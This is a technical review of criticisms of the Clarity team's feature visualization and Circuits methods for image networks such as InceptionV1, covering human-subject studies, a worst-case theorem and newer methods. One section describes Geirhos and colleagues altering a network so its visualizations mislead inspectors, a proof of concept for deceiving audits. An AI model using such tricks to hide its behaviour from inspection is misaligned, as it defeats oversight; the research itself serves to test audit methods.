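# Criticisms of the OpenAI Clarity team's feature visualization and Circuits methods

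## What the team claimed for its two methods

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training sets the millions of numbers inside a network automatically, so its builders cannot simply look up why it labels a photograph "dog". The Clarity team, a small group at OpenAI led by Chris Olah, tried to find out by studying the parts of image-recognition networks. Its two methods were feature visualization, which makes a synthetic picture of what one part of a network responds to, and Circuits, which involves analyzing by hand the weights that connect those parts.

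Olah's slides from his time at OpenAI, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, list Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov as the team and give its aim as reverse engineering, which meant recovering something like source code from a network's weights. Erhan and colleagues had introduced the core idea of feature visualization in 2009, before the team existed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), published from Google, presented the version that critics later tested, and Olah continued the work at OpenAI. He later co-founded Anthropic, where, according to Fortune (2026), he leads interpretability research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company turned from vision to language models. The criticisms mostly concern the earlier vision work.

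### Units, activations and InceptionV1

Most of that work was on one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the network sorts each photograph into one of 1,000 categories. Distill, the online journal that published the team's Circuits articles, said the network had around 10,000 neurons, a number "a group effort could attack".

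A photograph enters InceptionV1 as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers with names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, or 3b and 4c for short. A unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

A high activation means a strong response. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains that a unit in a convolutional layer applies the same weights to each overlapping patch of the image, so a single photograph gives hundreds of activations per unit. Researchers call that grid of values a channel. A neuron in a fully connected layer has no grid. This report calls both channels and neurons "units", though the team usually called both "neurons". The label 4b:409, for example, means unit 409 in layer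 4b.

### How feature visualization works

Let f(x) be the activation of a chosen unit when the input image is x. Feature visualization is a search for the image that makes this number as large as possible:

x* = arg max f(x)

where "arg max" means the x at which f is highest. For a channel, f is the average activation over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel version for most of their pictures, though the same search also works for a single position, a whole layer or one of the output categories.

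Nobody can try every possible image, so the program starts with random noise and gradually changes it to raise the activation. A network is differentiable, which means a computer can calculate for every pixel whether a slight change would raise the activation, and by how much. Together, these values form the gradient. The program adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, recalculates it, and repeats. The 2017 pictures took 2,560 steps each.

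The search fails when done this plainly, because it produces fine-grained speckle that strongly activates the unit but is almost meaningless to a person. The three authors linked the speckle to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. They traced part of it to layers that skip or pool positions, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and admitted that they did not fully understand the rest.

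Much of their article is therefore about restraint. Earlier researchers had penalised fine detail directly, for instance by blurring the picture at every step, which also removes genuine edges. Others had trained a second network to generate realistic images and searched only among its products, and then it is hard to tell what came from the network under study and what from the generator. The 2017 recipe relies on two milder devices:

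- Before each step the program disturbs the picture at random. It shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Speckle that works only with every pixel in exactly the right place stops paying off, while a larger shape survives.
- The program adjusts waves instead of raw pixels. It treats the picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns (the Fourier basis), scales them so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and recombines the colours so that they no longer vary together as they do in photographs. The peaks of f stay where they were, but the steepest way up changes, and it leads less often into speckle.

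The finished picture is thus not quite the arg max of f. In the account that Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give of the method, the search maximises an average of f over random disturbances τ:

x* = arg max E[f(τ(x))]

Fel (2025), in *Sparks of Explainability*, writes the general objective as the activation minus a penalty Ω(x) that keeps the image close to natural ones. The result depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the network. Those choices suited the networks of their time, but Fel and colleagues found that on newer architectures, such as vision transformers, the high-frequency noise returns no matter how many transformations researchers apply.

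### The case for synthetic images, and its caveats

An easier way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a dataset through the network and look at the photographs that activate the unit most. The team called these natural exemplars "dataset examples". Things often appear together in photographs, so these examples don't show which of them the unit is responding to. "Feature Visualization" (2017) argued that optimization was worth the extra trouble because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the ...".

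The natural exemplars of unit 4b:409, for example, are dog heads, but Olah pointed out in his slides that the unit might detect heads, or just snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The synthetic picture has a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, and he took this as confirmation that the unit is something close to a dog-head detector. Photographs alone could also mislead about unit 3b:379. Many of its strongest exemplars are clocks, but Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that it responds to the curve of the rim.

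The argument is good but limited. The search began with noise, so the unit's gradient played a large part in creating whatever structure the picture has. But the picture activates the unit at the extreme of its range, and ordinary photographs mostly produce much weaker activations. Cammarata and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves. They called the synthetic images "superstimuli", acknowledged that a unit might behave quite differently at lower activations, and wrote that there is "no substitute" for looking at its responses to real images.

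Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a related worry in 2017, that one picture may show only one "facet" of what a unit responds to. In their example, a single visualization of unit 143 in mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, which suggest the top of a dog's head. When they added a term to the objective that rewards several pictures for differing from one another, some of the pictures had no eyes, and fur texture became the better reading. Photographs from the dataset supported this reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The extra term can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, to make the pictures differ. They granted that photographs have an advantage here, because a dataset already contains varied examples at every level of activation.

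The pictures for unit 4e:55, however, showed cats, foxes and cars, and the authors concluded that single units may not be the right pieces into which to divide a network. "Feature Visualization" ends by calling the method a building block to combine with other tools, and says that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Later critics fairly quote that sentence, but it also means that the three authors never offered the method as sufficient.

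### Circuits and the three claims of "Zoom In"

Circuits was meant to supply some of the missing tools. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first in a series of short Distill articles, made three claims and labelled them speculative. It compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The team claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that people can rigorously study and understand them. It defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units, often just one unit. A feature counts as meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property that somebody can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The team knew that many colleagues disagreed. Some thought that image networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns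 people cannot perceive, and others thought that units that seem clear matter less than obscure ones.

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are the main obstacle. Olah and colleagues returned to 4e:55, which they now described as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they denied that any subtle common property links the three. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, an analyst has to make sense of 25 connections combined into one. The team suspected that polysemantic units form because they save room. In layer 4c they found a unit that detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because later layers can then still separate the signals. Because the team defined a feature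 as a direction, a clean feature may exist even where no clean unit does. Gorton (2024) later found some support for this in InceptionV1. Using sparse autoencoders, which extract such directions automatically, Gorton showed that at least some units that had looked uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, and the team claimed that people can read those weights as a small algorithm. The car unit in 4c, for instance, has weights that favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. A longer circuit, over four layers, handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and then merges the two. The team considered such readings more than stories because they can be proved wrong, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict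 what happens after a change to its weights. Olah reported one such test, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right.

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They thought Circuits research could continue if universality were false, though researchers would have to start again with each important model.

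### Seven kinds of evidence for one detector

The team's fullest case concerns the curve detectors in layer 3b, a family of ten units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units really do detect curves, and the later articles filled in the details:

1. Feature visualization of the units reliably produces curves, even with the term that rewards variety.
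2. The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected angle, and moderate activations go with flatter or tilted ones. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations of 3b:379, and his categories separated cleanly along its scale.
3. Artificial drawings of curves excite the units, in some cases to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
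4. As an experimenter rotates a photograph, one unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next orientation starts. Between them they cover the full circle.
5. The incoming weights amount to a method for finding curves. Between a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer and a full one at the same angle, the positive weights themselves lie along a curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation have an inhibiting effect.
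6. The later units that draw on curve detectors are ones for which curves are useful, such as detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.
7. Team members wrote the weights of a curve detector by hand, starting from nothing. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found that the resulting units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

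Feature visualization is one of seven arguments in the case for curve detectors, and three of the others come from the weights and do not rely on pictures. Showing that synthetic pictures can mislead would therefore not be enough to refute that case. Olah and colleagues accepted, however, that the seven arguments do not rule out the possibility that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus. Cammarata and colleagues estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of what the curve detector 3b:379 contributes on average, and they attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire.

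The team tested few other units as thoroughly as the curve detectors. For a dog-head detector deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues considered a visualization and a set of natural exemplars "already quite a strong argument" on their own, and noted that several of the other tests take much more effort for features of that kind. Olah also described using the pictures as "variable names", so that an analyst reading a circuit sees a synthetic dog head where the code would have 4b:409. Across most of InceptionV1, the team relied more on the pictures than its work on the curve detectors suggests. Published criticism has concentrated on three concerns: that people learn less about a unit from synthetic pictures than from ordinary photographs, that the pictures can misrepresent what the unit does, and that analyzing circuits by hand cannot scale to large networks.

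## Do the synthetic images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Before anyone had tested the team's methods on people, researchers disagreed about how to judge them. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no shared way of evaluating its results. Machine-learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, while human-computer interaction researchers tended to want user studies. The team preferred the standards of natural science. It thought the usual evaluations were about "whether an interpretability method is useful rather than whether we're learning true statements". It argued that its testable predictions about edited weights met the stricter standard. It accepted that this rigour limits scope, since a statement about one circuit covers far less than a statement about a whole network.

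Later in 2020, Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They too wanted falsifiable hypotheses, but they were much more suspicious of pictures, because an attractive picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. Their example, from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, was a unit that responds to static like that on an untuned television. Static is random variation around grey, so a search for the unit's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

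Morcos and Leavitt also doubted that single units were the right things to study. They had trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the degree to which a unit's response differs between categories, and found that the networks mostly did not need this selectivity and sometimes performed better with less of it. This is a reason not to explain a network by its most selective units. It counts less against the team's curve detectors, because a unit can detect curves reliably without favouring any one ImageNet category.

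The two sides agreed more than this suggests. Morcos and Leavitt's example of a strong hypothesis was that removing curve-selective units should reduce a network's accuracy on round objects, which is the kind of prediction the team had in mind. The two sides mainly disagreed about user studies. Morcos and Leavitt held that researchers should run them for any method meant to inform people. For feature visualization, they seem to be right even by the team's own standard. The team used the pictures as labels when it read circuits, so an analyst who is misled by a picture will make false statements about the circuit.

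### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen ran the first test of this kind in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used InceptionV1 with the same trained weights, software and settings as the 2017 work, and Olah answered some of their questions.

Participants did a forced-choice task. The left of the screen showed nine images that activate a certain unit very weakly, and the right showed nine that activate it very strongly. Between them were two photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants picked the photograph they thought strongly activates the unit, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. The side images were synthetic in some blocks of trials and natural exemplars in others, and a control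 condition had none.

In one trial, for a unit in layer 4a, the synthetic images on both sides contained eyes, with limb-like shapes on the left and earthy colours on the right. The correct answer was a photograph of a frog, which could plausibly match either side. For this unit, eight of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine of ten with photographs.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with this type of network, and covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 82±4 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 92±2 per cent with exemplar photographs (margins are two standard errors). With no reference images, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The synthetic images therefore helped a great deal, and this experiment is not evidence that they are meaningless. But the researchers had included the photographs only as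 a simple baseline, and participants made less than half as many errors with them as with the synthetic images. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were very confident much more often.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four arrangements. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 73±4 per cent with a photograph and 64±5 per cent with a synthetic image (the paper's abstract gives 65). With nine images on each side, as in the first experiment, they scored 91±3 and 72±4 per cent. The score for photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, but the score for synthetic images was ten points lower.

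The second experiment also compared 10 experts with 13 lay people and found no significant difference between them. This weakens the defence that interpreting the pictures takes training, though only three of the experts had worked with feature visualizations. Members of the Clarity team had spent thousands of hours studying units, and we can't tell from the experiment how well people with that much practice would do.

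Another suspicion was that the published visualizations had been chosen to look easier to interpret than most, but the evidence on this point favours the team. To check this, Borowski and colleagues had included in the first experiment nine units that looked especially easy to interpret, most of them from the 2017 article's overview. Participants did only slightly better on these than on the 36 random units. The difference was not significant for either kind of image alone, though an analysis of both together suggested a small effect.

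### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The main objection to the experiment is that participants had to judge photographs with extreme activations, and the natural exemplars were the same kind of image. Participants could match the exemplars to similar photographs, whereas the synthetic images looked unlike anything they had to judge.

Borowski and colleagues replied to this objection that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images, so natural images are the right test. They added that synthetic images were supposed to benefit from not having to look like photographs, because this let them show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. Any added precision did not help participants predict responses to photographs.

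The reply holds for what the experiment tested, but it does not settle the team's claim about causes. The task rarely required participants to distinguish between the features a unit might detect. With the dog-head unit 4b:409, for example, a participant who sees nine dogs on the right and picks the photograph with a dog in it will be correct whether the unit detects heads, snouts or fur.

The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the search once a synthetic image activated the unit as strongly as a photograph. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features, so this did not make the comparison fairer.

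Participants can also succeed by elimination. Some told Borowski and colleagues that they looked for the photograph that belonged with the weakly activating images, then chose the other one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can raise scores. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about what activates it strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent, but participants scored 60.0 per cent for units in the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for units in a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

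So a score of 92 per cent overstates how well people understand what activates a unit. Elimination may also favour natural exemplars, since it is probably easier to match a photograph with other photographs than with synthetic images. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because natural exemplars were still nine points ahead when participants saw one strongly activating image and could not use elimination.

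Borowski and colleagues listed other limits. They had tested one visualization method, had not tuned its settings for each layer, and had chosen extreme photographs to get the best performance they could. They also had not shown synthetic images and photographs together, which is how the 2017 article recommended using them.

### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audience members asked whether the images help people understand what causes a unit to respond, and the Tübingen group designed a new experiment to find out. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that people who understand these causes should be able to predict how changing an image affects the unit's response.

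The researchers started with a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a 90-by-90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the area it covered. They calculated the unit's activation for every possible position of the square and kept the copies of the photograph with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw both copies, along with nine reference images, and had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. For a dog-head detector, the right choice would normally be the copy in which the head is still visible.

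The study involved 323 crowdworkers, and the main comparison used 50 for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task themselves, to estimate how well people could do if they were informed and motivated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Natural exemplars | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
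| Five natural and four synthetic | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

All four kinds of reference image helped the crowdworkers a little. None helped significantly more than another, including the combination of synthetic and natural images, which the earlier experiments had left out. Much of the score did not depend on reference images. Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object is correct 63 per cent of the time, as is choosing the copy that covers the more uniform patch, such as blue sky.

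Crowdworkers who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less than those who saw natural exemplars did. The two groups scored 0.14 and 0.33 respectively, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the synthetic images had isolated the cause of each unit's response in a way people could recognise, the crowdworkers who saw them should have made more similar choices.

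Occlusion is a better test of causal understanding than a comparison of different photographs. The two copies differ only in what the square covers, so features that merely tend to appear together in photographs cannot explain the difference in activation. But Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a square of fixed size and shape cannot precisely cover the part that matters. The test can also show where the important part is without showing whether the unit responds to its shape, colour or texture. For example, someone who believes that 4b:409 detects snouts and someone who believes that it detects whole heads would usually choose the same copy.

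The best conditions also scored only seven points higher than the condition with no images, and the experiment covered just 18 units, so it could have missed a small advantage for one kind of image. The result is good evidence that synthetic images are not generally better than photographs at helping people understand what makes a unit respond. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they help an analyst decide whether a unit responds to a snout or a head.

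Others have since adopted the task. Fel used it on three networks to compare a newer visualization method with the 2017 one, and suggested repeating it with directions in a layer instead of single units. That would be useful because a polysemantic unit has no single cause for either kind of image to show.

### Other networks and weaker activations

Natural exemplars have continued to outperform synthetic images in the original task. The Tübingen researchers repeated the comparison online with some of the original units and got the same result. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) then extended it to nine networks and 767 units. Over 1,900 crowdworkers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

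They started from the hypothesis that larger networks might have units that are easier to interpret, because a larger network has more room to give each feature its own unit instead of storing several in superposition. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million images to 400 million. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped. Participants scored about 80 per cent with natural exemplars for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

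Natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images in every network where Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared the two. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so. Because the 2017 method was developed around InceptionV1 and might put other networks at a disadvantage, they adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the term that rewards variety for each network. They also included a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose synthetic images should contain less meaningless speckle. These images were much more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but natural exemplars still helped far more.

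The comparison between networks is less reliable than the comparison between kinds of image. Colin and colleagues pointed out that elimination raises scores by different amounts in different networks. Participants had scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on the vision transformer, but after Colin and colleagues subtracted what participants achieved with uninformative images, the transformer had the higher score, with 27 points to ResNet-50's 23.

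They therefore designed new tasks, in which participants clicked on the part of a photograph where they expected a feature to appear, or described the feature in words. Four large general-purpose models were less interpretable than an ordinary classifier of similar size, which again suggests that progress in capability does not make networks easier to understand. Participants saw synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, so the results do not show which helped. The results do support Morcos and Leavitt's warning about the feeling of understanding, because participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from the model DINOv2, yet it had the lowest score when they had to locate its features.

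Studies with human participants can cover only a small share of a network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results.

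Perhaps the most serious finding for the team's method is that synthetic images helped people little when the photographs activated a unit less strongly. In the standard task, participants judge two photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task for two networks with less extreme photographs and the same reference images. Even with photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than almost all other images, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. Accuracy with natural exemplars also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test synthetic images.

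This test would be unfair if a unit's weaker activations came from a separate kind of behaviour that the reference images were never meant to show. The researchers checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. That suggests the test was fair but doesn't prove it, since a polysemantic unit could respond to several unrelated things and still produce a smooth distribution. Either way, people who can recognise what activates a unit most strongly still can't predict much of its ordinary behaviour. This supports the Clarity team's own warning about lower activations, and suggests that photographs from the top of the range are only a partial remedy.

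A later paper, *Feature Accentuation* (2024), reports a result more favourable to synthetic images, though not to the team's version of them. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit, while a penalty keeps the network's internal activations close to those for the original. The experiment used photographs that strongly activate a unit but differ from its top exemplars. Participants had to predict which of two similar photographs would also activate the unit. They were correct 58.4 per cent of the time with the altered photographs, 55.9 per cent with the top exemplars and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for the new method, but it is small, and each average has a standard error of about five points. The paper also accepts the earlier finding that natural exemplars help more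 than conventional feature visualizations. Still, the exemplars' low score suggests that they help much less when a unit responds to a photograph unlike them.

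## Can a synthetic image misrepresent what a unit does?

When people do badly in a forced-choice task, the cause may be the people or the images. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first posted in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined whether a synthetic image can be a poor guide to a unit no matter who is looking at it. Several of them had worked on the Tübingen experiments.

They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data (here, photographs). Their formal definition instead calls a method m unreliable if there are two units u and v that behave differently but have the same visualization, m(u) = m(v). This is a demanding standard, because almost any method that reduces a unit to a few images will give some pairs of different units the same images.

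### A network altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues first showed that they could build a network with misleading visualizations. They added units to InceptionV1 that distinguish photographs from the images generated during a feature visualization search. The two are easy to tell apart because the search never produces anything like a photograph. The altered network can therefore behave normally on photographs and differently during a search. In their example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. They also swapped around the visualizations of a whole layer and made one unit's visualization resemble the Mona Lisa.

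The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The altered and original networks also classified 98.6 per cent of the photographs in NINCO the same way. These photographs show things that belong to none of ImageNet's categories.

A second construction, in ResNet-50, did not use the detector. It relied on synthetic images activating units far more strongly than photographs do, a gap that had also concerned Borowski and colleagues. It gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

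These constructions prove that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They are not evidence that this happens in ordinary, unaltered networks, and Geirhos and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. The constructions matter for audits because some researchers had proposed using feature visualization to inspect other people's models, and a company with something to hide could deceive an inspector who relied on the method.

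Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a particular trick is easy to detect once people know about it, and that the units feeding into a deceptive unit keep their original visualizations. An analyst who also traced the weights, as the Clarity team did, would probably have a fair chance of noticing the extra parts.

### A check on an ordinary network

The constructed networks process photographs and synthetic images by separate routes, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of a similar separation in an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how the network processes photographs of cats, the network should process the visualization much as it processes those photographs.

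They used units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category and there is no doubt about what it is supposed to detect. They fed pairs of images through the network and compared the activations in each layer using Spearman's rank correlation. This statistic is 1 if two sets of values have the same order from lowest to highest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They made three comparisons:

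- two photographs from the same category, such as two cats (s_same);
- two photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an airplane (s_diff);
- a photograph and a visualization of the same category (s_vis).

They then put the third result on a scale set by the other two:

scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means that, in that layer, a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than an airplane photograph does. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they picked ten categories at random, made ten visualizations for each and compared a sample of the pairs.

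The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Differences in the earliest layers would not matter much, since a visualization can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. But the low values extend into the middle of the network, where the 2017 article had described units that respond to parts of objects. In those layers, a good visualization of a cat should have some similarity to real images of cats.

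An anonymous reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar kind of image might do equally badly. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference values with less familiar photographs, from NINCO and from a newer version of the ImageNet test set. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same category in these collections were still much more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs were. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but they mention that synthetic images could be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. That seems quite likely, because NINCO contains only photographs.

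This is the paper's most important finding for everyday use of the method, but it is narrower than the paper's conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The experiment tested visualizations only of output units, while most of the Clarity team's work was on units inside the network. A curve detector in layer 3b, for example, has only a few layers before it, and its visualization might do better or worse on the check. The experiment also tested only InceptionV1, and the paper notes that other networks might give different results.

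Geirhos and colleagues point out that the higher similarity in late layers does not prove that the activations there came about in the same way. Nor does the low similarity in earlier layers prove that they came about differently. The correlation gives equal weight to every value in a layer, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them. A visualization and a photograph could differ in most of these values and still share the few that matter for the "cat" output. Checking this would require tracing which activations contribute to the output through the weights, which is closer to what the Clarity team meant by a circuit.

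Passing the check would not prove much either. Natural exemplars pass automatically, because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but people would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The 2017 article used synthetic images to try to avoid this confusion between causes and correlates.

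### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if the search found the image with the highest possible activation, and the user also had the image with the lowest, the user could conclude very little with certainty about the unit's response to other images.

They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives four things, the minimum and maximum activation and the images where they occur:

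Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The user must predict f(x) for every other image from these, using any rule. Success is measured by the largest error on any image. The user can always guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max, which gives an error of at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2.

The theorem is that for any rule and any function f, there is another function with the same four values on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The proof needs only two functions of a single input. One stays at the minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max, then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs to the maximum in the first half, then stays there. The user receives the same information about both, but at the halfway point one is at the minimum and the other at the maximum, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least half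 the range for at least one of them.

More familiar functions show the same problem. On the interval from 0 to 1, both x and x¹⁰ have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.8, the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. If the user knows only the extremes, any prediction for x = 0.8 will be wrong by at least 0.34 for one of the functions. The user cannot even tell which extreme the value is closer to, since 0.8 is closer to the maximum and 0.11 to the minimum.

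The half-range result holds for functions in general, for neural networks, for networks trained to the lowest possible expected error, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which never bend downwards, the bound is a quarter of the range. The easier task, predicting whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum, has no guarantee for any of these classes. Knowing a limit on how fast the function can change helps only if the limit is strict. Prediction is guaranteed for constant functions and for straight lines with one input. If the function in the example were known to be a straight line, the value of 0.8 could be worked out exactly. The guarantee fails even for linear functions when there is more than one input, and photographs have many thousands.

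This result concerns guarantees and does not measure how wrong people usually are. The rule has to work for every function in the class and every possible image, including noise that no analyst cares about. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the worst case. They add that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly produce, but they leave open how often it does.

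The participants in the earlier experiments did much better than chance with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this is consistent with the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images can suit some units, and for each of these there is another possible unit with the same images that would mislead the same person. This argument is valid, but that other unit need not exist in any trained network. The participants' scores suggest that people's way of reading the images often suits the units in InceptionV1, at least when the photographs are extreme ones.

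Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to natural exemplars, because two units can share their top five or ten photographs and respond differently to all other images. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

They tried to connect the theory to real units. If simple functions are easier to predict, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the search for a strongly activating image changed direction in its first steps. Units with straighter paths tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A second measure of linearity, based on the whole path, showed no relationship with interpretability, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

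### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues give milder advice than their title suggests. They call feature visualization a useful tool for analysing what happens inside a network, and recommend it for exploratory but not confirmatory work. An analyst may use a synthetic image to form the hypothesis that a unit detects snouts, but should not then count the same image as proof.

They also recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, including natural exemplars, and note that Olah's own articles recommend this too. They warn that the combination may still fail, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can also manipulate its top photographs. They thank Olah, among others, for discussions and feedback, and note that the people they thank do not necessarily share their opinions.

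By the standard of Geirhos and colleagues, a visualization and a set of exemplars give a well-supported hypothesis that still needs testing, for example with edited images or edited weights. The Clarity team's case for curve detectors already meets this standard, because feature visualization is only one of its seven arguments. The criticism applies more to units that the team examined less closely, such as the dog-head detector.

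### Redesigned methods

In 2023, Fel and colleagues introduced a method called MACO to improve the images. Like the 2017 method, it treats a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The 2017 method adjusts both. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases, so the search cannot fill the picture with fine speckle. The search can still change which objects a viewer sees, because people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

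Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 online participants, using the earlier task with partly covered photographs. In a pilot, people with no reference images were right 83 per cent of the time because one of the squares often covered only background, so the final version put that square on another object or another part of the same object. The odds of a correct answer were about 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images, while the 2017 method was not significantly better than no images. MACO is a clear improvement, but the study covered only output units and did not include natural exemplars, so it does not show whether MACO has closed the gap with photographs.

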